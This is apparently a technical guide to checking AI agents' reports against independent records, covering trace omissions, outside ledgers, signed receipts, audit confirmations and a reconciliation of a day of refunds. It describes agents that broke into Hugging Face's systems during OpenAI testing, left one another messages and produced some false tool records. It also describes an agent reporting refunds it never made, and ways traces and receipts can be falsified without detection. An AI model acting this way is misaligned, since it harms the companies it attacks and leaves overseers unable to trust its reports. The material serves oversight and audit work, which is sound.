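Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature in the published formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore alter that number or the selected facts in a stored receipt without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, a developer could sign every field, or keep the full output and recompute the facts from it.

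Even with that fix, the harness signs its own receipts, so ruling out a false receipt requires a record from the payment provider, such as a receipt signed with the provider's key.

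## Traces that leave out or invent steps

Checking an agent's claims against its trace only works if the trace is accurate. A harness can leave out steps that happened or record steps that didn't, even when no one intends to deceive. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the program running an agent crashes just after a service creates a support ticket, and the transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call.

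In their Hearsay study, Dai and colleagues tested whether someone who wasn't present at a run can detect when its trace leaves out or invents steps. Five coding harnesses attempted fourteen tasks twice each, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs. All five harnesses ran with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three also ran with GPT-5.5. Software outside the harness kept a ledger of each run, which the researchers later compared with the harness's trace.

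### The calls missing from SWE-agent's traces

Dai and colleagues also ran the comparison on unaltered traces, and made an unplanned finding that tool calls were missing from those of SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they had run exactly as released. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one run, the ledger had four messages and the trace had only the last two. Those two were genuine and in the right order, so nothing in the trace showed that messages were missing.

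With GPT-5.5, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 traces left out at least one tool call. The model sent 412 calls in those 28 runs, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the traces. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 included an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 were unexplained. SWE-agent reported the refusals in the model's next prompt, so the model received information about the run that the trace lacks.

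The problem was less common with other models than with GPT-5.5. An automatic comparison found misleading SWE-agent traces in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. It caught only 15 of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 traces because its thresholds, fixed in advance, allowed some missing calls. If a firm switches to a model that sends several calls at once, its traces could therefore start losing entries even though the harness hasn't changed. Of all 365 unaltered traces in the study, 33 were misleading, 31 from SWE-agent and two from aider.

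A refused call never runs, so the counterparty has no record of it either. Refused calls matter when investigating what the agent tried to do.

### Why a seal doesn't expose the gap

A hash chain can't reveal missing entries, because it covers only what the harness wrote. The chain passed verification on all 28 aider traces that Dai and colleagues had falsified, including 14 with an invented statement that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and passed every test. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which describes a sealed log of this kind, explicitly states that completeness is not a goal.

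Of the sixteen frameworks in the Hearsay audit, thirteen have no append-only audit log. The other three have one, but the framework itself writes it, and only one adds a checksum. The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code, whose source code isn't public.

The two models that read the code had to quote a file and line for every verdict. They agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and disagreed only about whether aider deserved partial credit. People who judged that case without seeing the models' verdicts gave it none. People also rechecked 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just below the 80% agreement that Dai and colleagues had required, so the paper draws no conclusions about those properties.

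### What readers can tell from a trace

To test whether a careful reader could still notice that a trace is wrong, Dai and colleagues gave traces from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs to three models from different vendors. The models also received two documents from the benchmark, the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code. These were the only evidence that the harness hadn't written. Each model had to say what the agent did, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the trace, and to quote the passages it relied on.

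A fixed rule then labeled each quoted passage by its author. Any passage not in the agent's own words counted as corroborated, including tool output that the harness had saved. The models labeled their own quotations too.

To study alterations, the researchers copied 115 traces and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Twenty people also judged the traces, with three people judging each copy, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

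| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Corroborated under the rule | Altered traces flagged | Unaltered traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

Traces are useful for finding out what went wrong, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But the models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, so a model's claim that its findings are corroborated is a poor guide to which parts of a trace to trust. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two documents written outside the harness. Those documents can establish the fault and the final code, but not what the agent did in between.

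In the Hearsay test, Gemini flagged the most altered traces, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate alone can mislead. A model that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of four kinds of fault, although none of the faults changed the reply. It flagged clean runs at the same rate. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones. For the Hearsay test, this gives 43 percentage points for both Gemini and Claude, 29 for DeepSeek and 27 for the human readers.

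Claude and Gemini tie on that measure, but Gemini would create far more work. If a firm had 1,000 traces and 10 had been altered, at these rates Claude would flag about 5 altered traces and 52 unaltered ones, while Gemini would flag about 9 altered traces and 413 unaltered ones.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek whether the falsified aider traces were faithful accounts, and mixed in honest traces of the same tasks. Claude called 7 of the 14 traces with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 traces with the invented test report, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that report as the agent's own words every time.

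In the Claude runs, the rate at which the models named the fault changed by at most two points when they were given the outside ledger. The researchers used fixed rules, rather than the models, to look for alterations with the ledger.

### How the outside ledger works

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging built into the agent's software, or harness, from observation at the harness's outer boundaries. A harness has two unavoidable boundaries, because it must call the model and act on the environment, such as the computer's files and programs. The ledger in the Hearsay study records activity at both.

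1. At the model boundary, the harness can reach the model only through a proxy, which logs every request and reply.
2. At the environment boundary, a recorder logs every program that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs each program's exit code, which shows whether the program reported success.
3. The ledger accepts new rows but no edits. Its rows form a hash chain, and a public timestamping service dates the latest one.
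4. Another small program copies the trace while the harness is writing it, which exposes any later edit to the file.
5. After the run, a script splits the trace into units. A unit is one piece of text from the agent, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. Each trace format needs its own splitting rule, 15 to 26 lines long.
6. The script looks for each model-boundary unit in the trace. A missing unit is an omission.
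7. It then looks for each unit of the trace in the ledger. A unit without a match is an invention or a changed entry. The whole unit must match a single row, so that scattered phrases from the ledger can't add up to a match.
8. The script drops findings that fall under a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

Here is how the comparison might look for the refund agent.

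| Unit | Outside ledger | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to refund order 1041 | Present | Present | Match |
| Call to refund order 1042 | Present | Absent | Omitted |
| Provider's reply about order 1041 | Status "pending" | Status "succeeded" | Changed |
| Agent's message that it emailed every customer | Absent | Present | Invented |
| Output of the last tool call | Absent | Present | Exempt |

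The last row is exempt because a run can end before the harness sends the final output back to the model, in which case the proxy never receives it.

Exemptions depend on an entry's place in the trace's structure, never on its wording. For aider, Dai and colleagues first drafted an exemption for messages that contained the harness's standard error text. They replaced it before finalizing the rules because a false entry could also contain that text.

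The ledger needs little extra time or space. In a timing test, the proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The information the ledger must keep was 1.08 times the size of the traces. The stored ledger was 2.78 times their size because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole trace file at every step and the copying program saved each version.

### How many alterations it found

An auditor normally has one trace and no clean copy to compare it with, so the main tests used one trace at a time. The first used traces from the DeepSeek runs, which the researchers hadn't used to write the splitting rules. The GPT-5.5 test was stricter because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run.

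| | DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Removed entries reported | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Changed entries reported | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Added entries reported | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations reported | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Unaltered traces flagged by the trace-to-ledger check | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions | 0 of 84 |

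Most of the 37 false alarms came from the final tool output, which never went back to the model. Dai and colleagues had exempted this output for cline, one of the five harnesses, but not for SWE-agent or mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent alone accounted for 27 of the 37. Extending the exemption, and adding one for aider's error messages, left a single false alarm. But they made these changes after reading the traces, so 1 in 115 isn't a reliable estimate of the rate on new traces.

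A later test removed that doubt by running cline and opencode, the remaining harnesses, with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms in the trace-to-ledger check. In total, that check raised no false alarms on 140 unaltered traces, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%.

Rules that never flag a trace would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered traces with the ledger from a run of a different task, and the check flagged all 199.

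The ledger-to-trace check found missing units in 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 traces. These were real omissions, since SWE-agent had dropped the calls. In a milder case from the later runs, the check flagged 6 of 28 traces because Cline had shortened long file contents in its own record. A firm would need to decide in advance whether shortened text counts as a discrepancy.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a model that knew the rules could add false entries without being detected. The test exposed a gap, which they closed before testing again.

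### When the model gets false information too

A log of model traffic can't expose a harness that gives the model the same false information it writes in the trace. Dai and colleagues tested this by making mini-SWE-agent replace a failing test's output with a pass before the model or the trace received it. Of 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to replace. The proxy logging model traffic recorded the false pass each time because the harness had sent it. The test program's real exit code, recorded at the environment boundary, contradicted the false pass in all 11 runs. The same check raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

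Records from the environment boundary are also needed when the harness doesn't falsify its trace. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a command between the model's request and the program that runs it. In developers' sessions on Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, for example by cutting off a long argument or removing a backslash. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. The trace and the proxy's log would both contain the command as the model wrote it, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Detecting it requires a record of what the program received.

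### What the ledger can't establish

The final tool output is the largest blind spot, because in a coding run it may be the last test result. The only changed entry that the comparison missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was a "FAILED" changed to "PASSED" in the last output. An exit code can expose a false pass, but it gives no other information about what the program printed. The trace-to-ledger check also skips the prompts that the harness writes, since no outside party confirms them.

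The tasks were short, and all of them involved code. An agent that works for hours may summarize or shorten its earlier messages, as cline did with long files, and each such change could need another exemption. Agents that issue refunds or send email act through outside services, and a log of local programs and files shows little more than the connection. Their reports of those actions have to be checked against the service's own records.

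The comparison also depends on the harness being unable to reach the ledger or bypass the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the harness no network route except the proxy and no permission to write the outside rows. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of the 84 runs.

Nothing in this setup stops the operator, the firm that runs the proxy and the ledger, from rewriting the ledger to match a false trace. A customer in dispute with the firm would therefore need a copy that the firm doesn't control, and the model provider may have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte.

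Such copies aren't always available. For cline and opencode, which receive replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% of cline's calls and 74% of opencode's. The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so a firm that wants this evidence should collect it promptly. The provider's copy covers only the messages between the harness and the model. It can confirm that the model asked for a refund, but not that the payment provider issued one.

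## Confirmations and signed receipts from the other party

When an AI agent reports that it issued a refund, only the payment provider can confirm that the money went out. Auditors have a similar problem when a company reports money in a bank account, and they usually write to the bank to check. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2022), the Irish edition of the international rules, defines an external confirmation as a written reply that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. An answer by phone doesn't meet this definition until the party puts it in writing.

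### How auditors ask

A positive request asks the outside party to reply in every case, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the party disagrees. With a negative request, the auditor has to treat silence as agreement, even though the letter may have been lost or never read. A firm that emails 200 customers "We have refunded you $25, please tell us if this is wrong" is sending negative requests. A customer who never got the money might complain, but one who got $250 by mistake has little reason to.

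The international standard lets auditors rely on negative requests alone only under four conditions. The auditor must have judged the risk of error low and tested the company's controls. The items must be numerous, small and alike. The auditor must also expect very few discrepancies and know of no reason for recipients to ignore the letters. Under the US rule, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), negative requests are never sufficient by themselves. A day of $25 refunds would meet the condition about small, similar items, but a firm that has just started using an agent has no history to show that errors are rare.

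Positive requests can also produce careless answers, because a clerk may agree to a figure without looking it up. To reduce this risk, auditors can send a blank request, which leaves out the amount for the other party to fill in. Fewer people answer these because they take more work. For a refund, the blank version is "Which refunds have you made against this payment?" A provider that had refunded the payment twice could truthfully answer yes to "Did you refund $25?", and the second refund would go unnoticed.

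Both standards require the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies without going through the company. Under IAASA's standard, the auditor should also test some or all of the addresses before sending anything. If a reply reaches the company first, the PCAOB's standard has the auditor ask for it to be sent again directly, and treat it as no reply if that doesn't happen. The PCAOB's warning signs of tampering include a reply from a different address, a missing signature, and no copy of the original request. An auditor who doubts an email can phone the supposed sender.

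When another business carries confirmation requests and replies electronically, the auditor has to find out whether the company under audit could override that business's controls, for instance through part ownership. If so, the auditor can't use the service. The same rule applies to a provider's reply that reaches an outside checker through the agent's harness or its operator's gateway.

If nobody answers, the auditor writes again and then looks for other evidence. This could be a later payment or a shipping document for money that a customer owes, or the customer's bank statement for a refund. In some cases only a confirmation will do, and if none arrives, the auditor has to consider how that affects the audit opinion. Management may also refuse to let the auditor write to someone, perhaps because of a lawsuit. The auditor then has to check whether the reason is genuine and reconsider the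 risk of fraud. A customer's auditor should do the same if an agent's operator won't let them contact the payment provider.

### Wirecard's missing money

The German payments company Wirecard said a trustee held large sums for it at OCBC Bank in Singapore. From 2016 to 2018 its auditor, EY, didn't ask OCBC directly about the money, according to a Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. It has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws.

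The fraud nearly came to light in March 2016, when a director of the trustee firm made a statement that Wirecard's managers had to explain away. The Irish Times (2023) reports that the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for accounts there. Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC later denied that Wirecard or the trustee had ever had such an account with it. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that in June 2020 the Philippine banks told EY the paperwork for the €1.9 billion was "spurious".

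EY had heard from a trustee outside the company, but it should have asked the bank, which would have known whether the account existed. The screenshots were even weaker evidence because they came from people with something to hide. A screenshot of a payment provider's dashboard has the same weakness if it comes from the company that runs the agent.

Wirecard was an extreme case of a common failing. The PCAOB replaced its confirmation standard in 2023 partly because inspectors kept finding problems with auditors' confirmations (Federal Register, 2023). It had also taken action against auditors who lost control of the confirmation process.

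### Who signs the receipt

A digital signature removes part of the channel problem. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the message, whatever route it took. The reader still needs to know who holds the private key, because that party can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. The table groups current designs for agents' receipts by signer.

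| Signer | Designs | Who could issue a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent Passport System | A faulty or compromised agent |
| Harness or agent platform | Agent Receipts, Basu's runtime receipts | Whoever controls the harness |
| Operator's gateway | Pipelock, Attested Intelligence, two IETF drafts | The operator |
| Receiving service | Sello, one mode of Signet | The service, or someone who steals its key |

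Even a receipt signed by the agent has some use, since it stops the agent's side from later changing its account of what happened. A payment mandate, which a customer signs to authorize a purchase, records what the customer permitted and is mainly useful in disputes.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) applies the same separation of author and signer to scientific papers. It calls for signed records that tie a paper's numbers to the computation that produced them. An independent service would hold the signing key, because researchers who held it could sign any result they liked.

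### How Sello works

Sello, a protocol that Figuera published in draft in May 2026, assumes that both an agent and its operator may be dishonest. If a shop uses a support agent hosted by another company, for example, the shop is the agent's owner and the hosting company is its operator.

Before the agent starts, it gets an authorization token, a signed pass that it presents to each service. The token contains the shop's public encryption key, which lets a service encrypt a message that only the shop can read.

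1. The agent asks the payment provider for a refund and presents the token. The provider checks the signature of whoever issued it.
2. The provider issues the refund or refuses.
3. The provider writes a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and the result: success, error or denied.
4. The provider encrypts the receipt with the shop's key.
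5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key. An unencrypted header identifies the signing key and contains a hash of the token and the address of a public log.
6. It sends everything to that log, which returns a proof that the entry is there.
7. Later, the shop hashes its copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that hash.
8. For each entry, the shop checks the log's address, the proof and the provider's signature, using a registry of providers' public keys.
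9. The shop decrypts the receipt. It rejects any receipt that fails one of these checks.

The log computes one fingerprint from all its entries, and independent witnesses sign that fingerprint. If the log's operator changed an old entry, the fingerprint would no longer match the one the witnesses signed.

| Part of Sello | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The agent or operator inventing or altering a receipt |
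| Shop's key inside the signed token | The agent substituting another key, which would leave the shop unable to read its receipts |
| Encryption | Other readers of the log seeing the receipt's contents |
| Witnessed public log | Anyone secretly changing or removing a logged receipt |
| Time assigned by the log | A thief with the provider's key evading its cancellation by backdating receipts |

Suppose someone steals the provider's signing key on 3 March and the provider cancels it as of 9 March. The shop rejects any receipt signed with that key if the log received it on or after 9 March, whatever date the receipt contains. Receipts logged before 3 March are still good. Receipts logged from 3 to 8 March pass every check, but the thief may have forged some of them.

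A standard Sello receipt contains only hashes of the request and reply, which limits its use in reconciliation. The shop can confirm a refund in its trace by hashing the logged request and comparing the result with the receipt. If the trace omits the refund, the receipt shows only that a call succeeded and when, not who was refunded or how much. The format allows extra fields, so a provider could add the amount and refund number, and the encryption would keep them private. The shop also needs a copy of every token the agent used, since it can't search for a token it doesn't know about.

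In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and checking one took 0.28. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. A provider handling 1,000 calls a second would use almost half of one processor core to create receipts.

The test replaced the public log with a stand-in running inside the same program, so these figures exclude the time needed to reach a real one. Figuera suggests that providers answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background. A provider that crashed between the two steps could have issued a refund without publishing a receipt.

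### What Sello misses

If the agent uses only services that don't issue receipts, the shop finds nothing in the log and can't tell whether the agent was idle. The shop would also get no receipt if the agent used another person's token, because the provider would encrypt the receipt for that person. Figuera suggests having certain services issue receipts at fixed intervals, so that a gap would indicate that someone had suppressed them. The operator could block those receipts too, and Figuera hasn't built this part.

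A provider that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for a refund that never happened. Receipts from other services may help, since a real refund followed by an email to the customer should also produce a receipt from the mail service. A dishonest provider can also sign an old event again as if it were new. Sello merges receipts that have the same signer, token, action, hashes and time to the second, so a copy with a later time would count as a second event.

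Searching the log can also miss receipts. The proof in step 6 shows that an entry is in the log, not that the log returned every matching entry. If 20 receipts match the token and the log returns only 10, those 10 still pass the checks. The omission may be accidental. Sello's first version uses a public log called Rekor, which may not support searches by token hash without extra software. The owner may also have searched a different log from the one the provider used.

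Figuera lists three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a given size, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or providers could publish to several logs. The first version of Sello guarantees none of them. Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, handles a similar problem by registering every run of an experiment that it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record shows how many runs the researchers left out. It can't count runs it doesn't observe.

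A payment provider could similarly number the receipts for each token. A gap in the numbers would then show that receipts were missing, unless the missing ones were the most recent.

Other weaknesses are practical. If the shop loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts. Anyone can see which provider signed an entry, and anyone with the token can find and count the agent's receipts. The registry of public keys is a single signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap.

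The biggest obstacle is that providers have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. Providers might join if the law required it, if payment systems settled only with services that issue receipts, or if customers were willing to pay more for those services. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but getting services to join a scheme like Sello would probably take a further rule that specified a receipt format.

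### Signet, Agent Receipts and the IETF drafts

Signet, maintained by William Hou, is the closest of these designs to Sello. It works with the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools. Since version 0.4, the tool's server can sign its response with its own key. Signet has no public log, and its encryption key comes from the signing identity instead of being a separate key that belongs to the owner. In May 2026, its list of trusted keys was a manually edited file.

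Figuera's comparison nevertheless scores Signet as having no receiver-side signing, which doesn't fit that description. One possible reason is that the firm running an agent often runs the tool servers too, in which case the server's signature is the operator's own. A reconciler who gets a co-signed receipt should find out who runs the server.

Agent Receipts, an open specification maintained by Otto Jongerius, has the agent platform sign the receipts. It's simpler to adopt because it doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but this also means no outside party confirms the agent's actions.

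The two IETF drafts also leave signing to the operator's side. In Tom Farley's draft, a proxy between the agent and the tool server signs its decisions to allow or refuse access. The draft doesn't include a public log or encryption for a recipient. In Joseph Michalak's AgentROA, the operator's outgoing gateway signs the receipts, which are meant for a public log.

Both were individual proposals in May, without the backing of an IETF working group. The SCITT working group is standardizing receipts from public logs, but its drafts covered software supply chains and other artifacts, not agents' tool calls. Figuera gives no user numbers for any of these designs, so published specifications and code are the only evidence of progress. Today, a firm that wants a record from its payment provider has to look it up.

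### Reading back from the service

The usual substitute for a receipt is to query the service's own list of transactions. The PCAOB accepts something similar from auditors, who may check a company's cash by looking directly at the bank's records, for example on the bank's secure website. For refunds, the check could go like this:

1. The reviewer signs in to the provider with a separate account that can read but not change anything.
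2. The reviewer downloads every refund for the period, including pending and failed ones, whether or not the trace lists it.
3. The reviewer saves the download unedited, with the query and the time.
4. After a delay, the reviewer runs the same query again and compares the two downloads.

The second download catches refunds that the provider listed late or whose status has changed. If a refund is still missing, the reviewer should ask the provider about it.

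A list of this kind usually shows the current state, which may not reflect everything that happened. An agent can send an email and then delete it from the Sent folder, and if it changes an order twice, the order page may show only the final version. To find these actions, a reviewer needs the service's event log, which the service may not keep or let customers see.

The list also covers only the account the reviewer queries. A refund made through a second account or another provider won't appear, so the reviewer should first identify every account the agent could have used. Even within one account, the reviewer's permissions or a default date filter can hide entries.

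A saved download is also weaker evidence than a signed receipt if someone else has to rely on it, because the reviewer could have edited the file. A customer who doubted the file would have to check the provider's records independently, and the list may have changed by then.

### The records of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each company had records of the events, but for several days neither knew that the other was investigating them.

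Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected it earlier that week. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions but didn't know which model was behind them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, which it had no reason yet to connect with Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies found the link on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved, and it contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company, and OpenAI had found the same account. These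 shared values served as correlation identifiers, although nobody had created them for that purpose. OpenAI disclosed its part publicly on 21 July.

| Holder | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform's logs, and the agents' own logs, recovered from a third party's sandbox | Whose agents they were |
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and messages they left for one another | Exact times of individual actions, and parts of many transcripts |

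Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July by matching the recovered logs with its own (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The recovered logs came from the agents' side, so Hugging Face's logs were the independent check. Fortune (2026) reports that when Hugging Face published its 23-page account, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own earlier statement. The first detailed public history therefore relied largely on the records of the company the agents had attacked, though OpenAI contributed to it.

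Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

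To measure how much was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Some communication had also taken place outside that board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset during the runs.

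The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, when agents might already have been able to edit it. The researchers found no sign that any had edited it, but couldn't rule it out. Some of the agents' tool records were false.

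The material was too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do much of the analysis. It missed a large amount of data for an early draft of one chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.

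## Clearing the unmatched entries: a worked day

Once a reviewer has downloaded the payment provider's ledger, the firm can work out what happened on its day of 200 refunds. The agent's final report and the ledger for 6 March both show 200 refunds of $25, but only because six differences cancel out:

200 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 200

The unmatched entries are, in order, a refund the agent claimed but never requested, a request the gateway answered from a stored reply, a duplicate after a timeout, a refund an employee made through the agent's account, a refund the provider dated after midnight, and one carried over from 5 March.

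### From 200 cases to 200 ledger entries

| What the reconciler counts | Number | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent reported as refunded | 200 | |
| Cases with a refund call in the trace | 199 | The agent made no call for case 31 |
| Refund calls in the trace | 201 | The agent tried again in cases 112 and 140 |
| Requests the gateway received | 202 | The client library resent the request for case 163 |
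| Requests the gateway forwarded | 201 | The gateway answered case 58 from storage |
| Requests the provider received | 200 | The network lost the first request for case 140 |
| Refunds the provider carried out | 199 | The repeat for case 163 had the same idempotency key |
| Refunds in the ledger for 6 March | 200 | The employee's refund and the one from 5 March came in; case 200 moved to 7 March |

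The provider's request log also contained 200 requests, so its total would have matched the 200 cases even though cases 31 and 58 never reached the provider.

Cases 140 and 163 need no action, because each customer got one refund. The agent reused the original key in case 140, so if the first request arrives late, it can't cause a second refund as long as the provider still holds the key.

To find the differences, the reconciler matches cases to ledger entries by the payment that was refunded, using each entry only once. Cases 31, 58 and 200 have no ledger entry, and three refunds in the ledger have no case.

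| Unmatched entry | Test that identifies it | Action owed | Correcting entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 31 | Neither the trace nor the gateway's log has a refund call | Refund the customer | Marks the agent's claim as false and gives the new refund's number |
| Case 58 | The gateway didn't forward the request, and the refund number in its reply belongs to case 85 | Refund the customer | Marks the "success" in the trace as false and gives the new refund's number |
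| Second refund for case 112 | Both refunds reverse one payment, and the trace has a timeout and a retry with a new key | Recover $25 | Adds the second refund to the firm's record |
| Refund with no case | No call in the trace, no request at the gateway, and a browser login in the provider's log | Investigate | Adds the refund, with the employee's name and reason |
| Case 200 | The request left just before midnight and the provider's clock had passed it | Wait for the ledger of 7 March | None; the item stays open for a day |
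| Refund requested on 5 March | Its payment matches an item left open on 5 March | None | Closes that item |

The firm should send the refund for case 58 by a route that bypasses the cache, or the gateway may return its stored response again. The firm can reuse the original key because the provider never received it. The agent may also have emailed the customers in cases 31 and 58 to say that their money was on its way. If so, the firm should send them corrections.

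The customer in case 112 had paid $60, so the provider had no reason to reject a second $25 refund. The firm can ask for the money back or write it off, but the person who runs the agent shouldn't make that decision.

The refund with no case takes the most care, because an agent that bypassed the gateway would also leave a ledger entry with no gateway record. The browser login suggests that a person issued the refund, and finding the customer's request in an employee's inbox would support that. The item stays open until someone finds such evidence. Giving the employee a separate login would prevent the same confusion next time.

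The reconciler can now adjust the two totals as a bookkeeper does in a bank reconciliation.

| | Agent's report | Provider's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds shown | 200 | 200 |
| Case 31, never requested | −1 | |
| Case 58, answered from storage | −1 | |
| Duplicate for case 112 | | −1 |
| Employee's refund | | −1 |
| Case 200, dated 7 March | | +1 |
| Refund requested on 5 March | | −1 |
| Cases refunded | 198 | 198 |

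The firm had claimed in advance that each refund reverses the payment in one case file, once. The duplicate refund for case 112 contradicts that claim. The claim covers only refunds that went out, so cases 31 and 58 don't bear on it, but they show that the final report was false.

A correcting entry needs its own date and author, a reference to the entry it corrects, the evidence, and the reference number of any refund or recovery that followed. In case 58, the original "success" stays in the trace, because changing it to "failed" would erase the evidence that the firm's gateway had sent the agent a false confirmation. The item closes when the new refund appears in the ledger.

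### The closest record for each fact

Each log in the example is good evidence for some facts and poor evidence for others.

| Fact | Closest record | When to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The message or case file in the support system | Someone edited the case after the agent read it |
| What a person approved | The authorization server's log | The agent could act through the person's signed-in session |
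| What the harness sent | The gateway's log | The agent had another route, or the gateway couldn't read the traffic |
| What took effect | The provider's ledger | The refund is still pending, the download is partial, or the agent used a second account |
| What the agent believed | The messages the model received and wrote, as logged by a proxy | Part of the run is missing, or the model gave a misleading reason |

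The two false claims in the agent's report look the same in the ledger, but the last row distinguishes them. In case 58, the model had received a success reply with a refund number, so the gateway was at fault. In case 31, it had received nothing about a refund, so the agent was at fault.

A record can also be accurate while the firm's copy of it is wrong. In *My agent swarm had a productive night. My pipeline lied about it*, Lydon describes leaving a group of coding agents to work through a queue of tickets overnight. The database that collected their transcripts showed 95 sessions, 99 turns and no subagents, although the first session had started a dozen subagents within seconds. The program that imported the transcripts was written for another product's format, so it counted a session with 47 model replies as about three turns. The correct figures were in separate session files that the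 program skipped.

Lydon then reconstructed the night from the 37 closed tickets in the ticket table and the 20 commits in the code repository's history. These records are better evidence than the agents' own reports, provided the agents had no permission to rewrite the records. But the agents had closed the tickets themselves, so the table shows only that an agent marked the work as finished, not that it solved the problem.

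Fixing the importer didn't repair the database, because the importer skipped files whose size hadn't changed. Lydon had to force it to read all 95 sessions again. Replacing a bad copy like this doesn't break the rule against overwriting, because the original transcripts don't change.

### How often to run, and when to close an item

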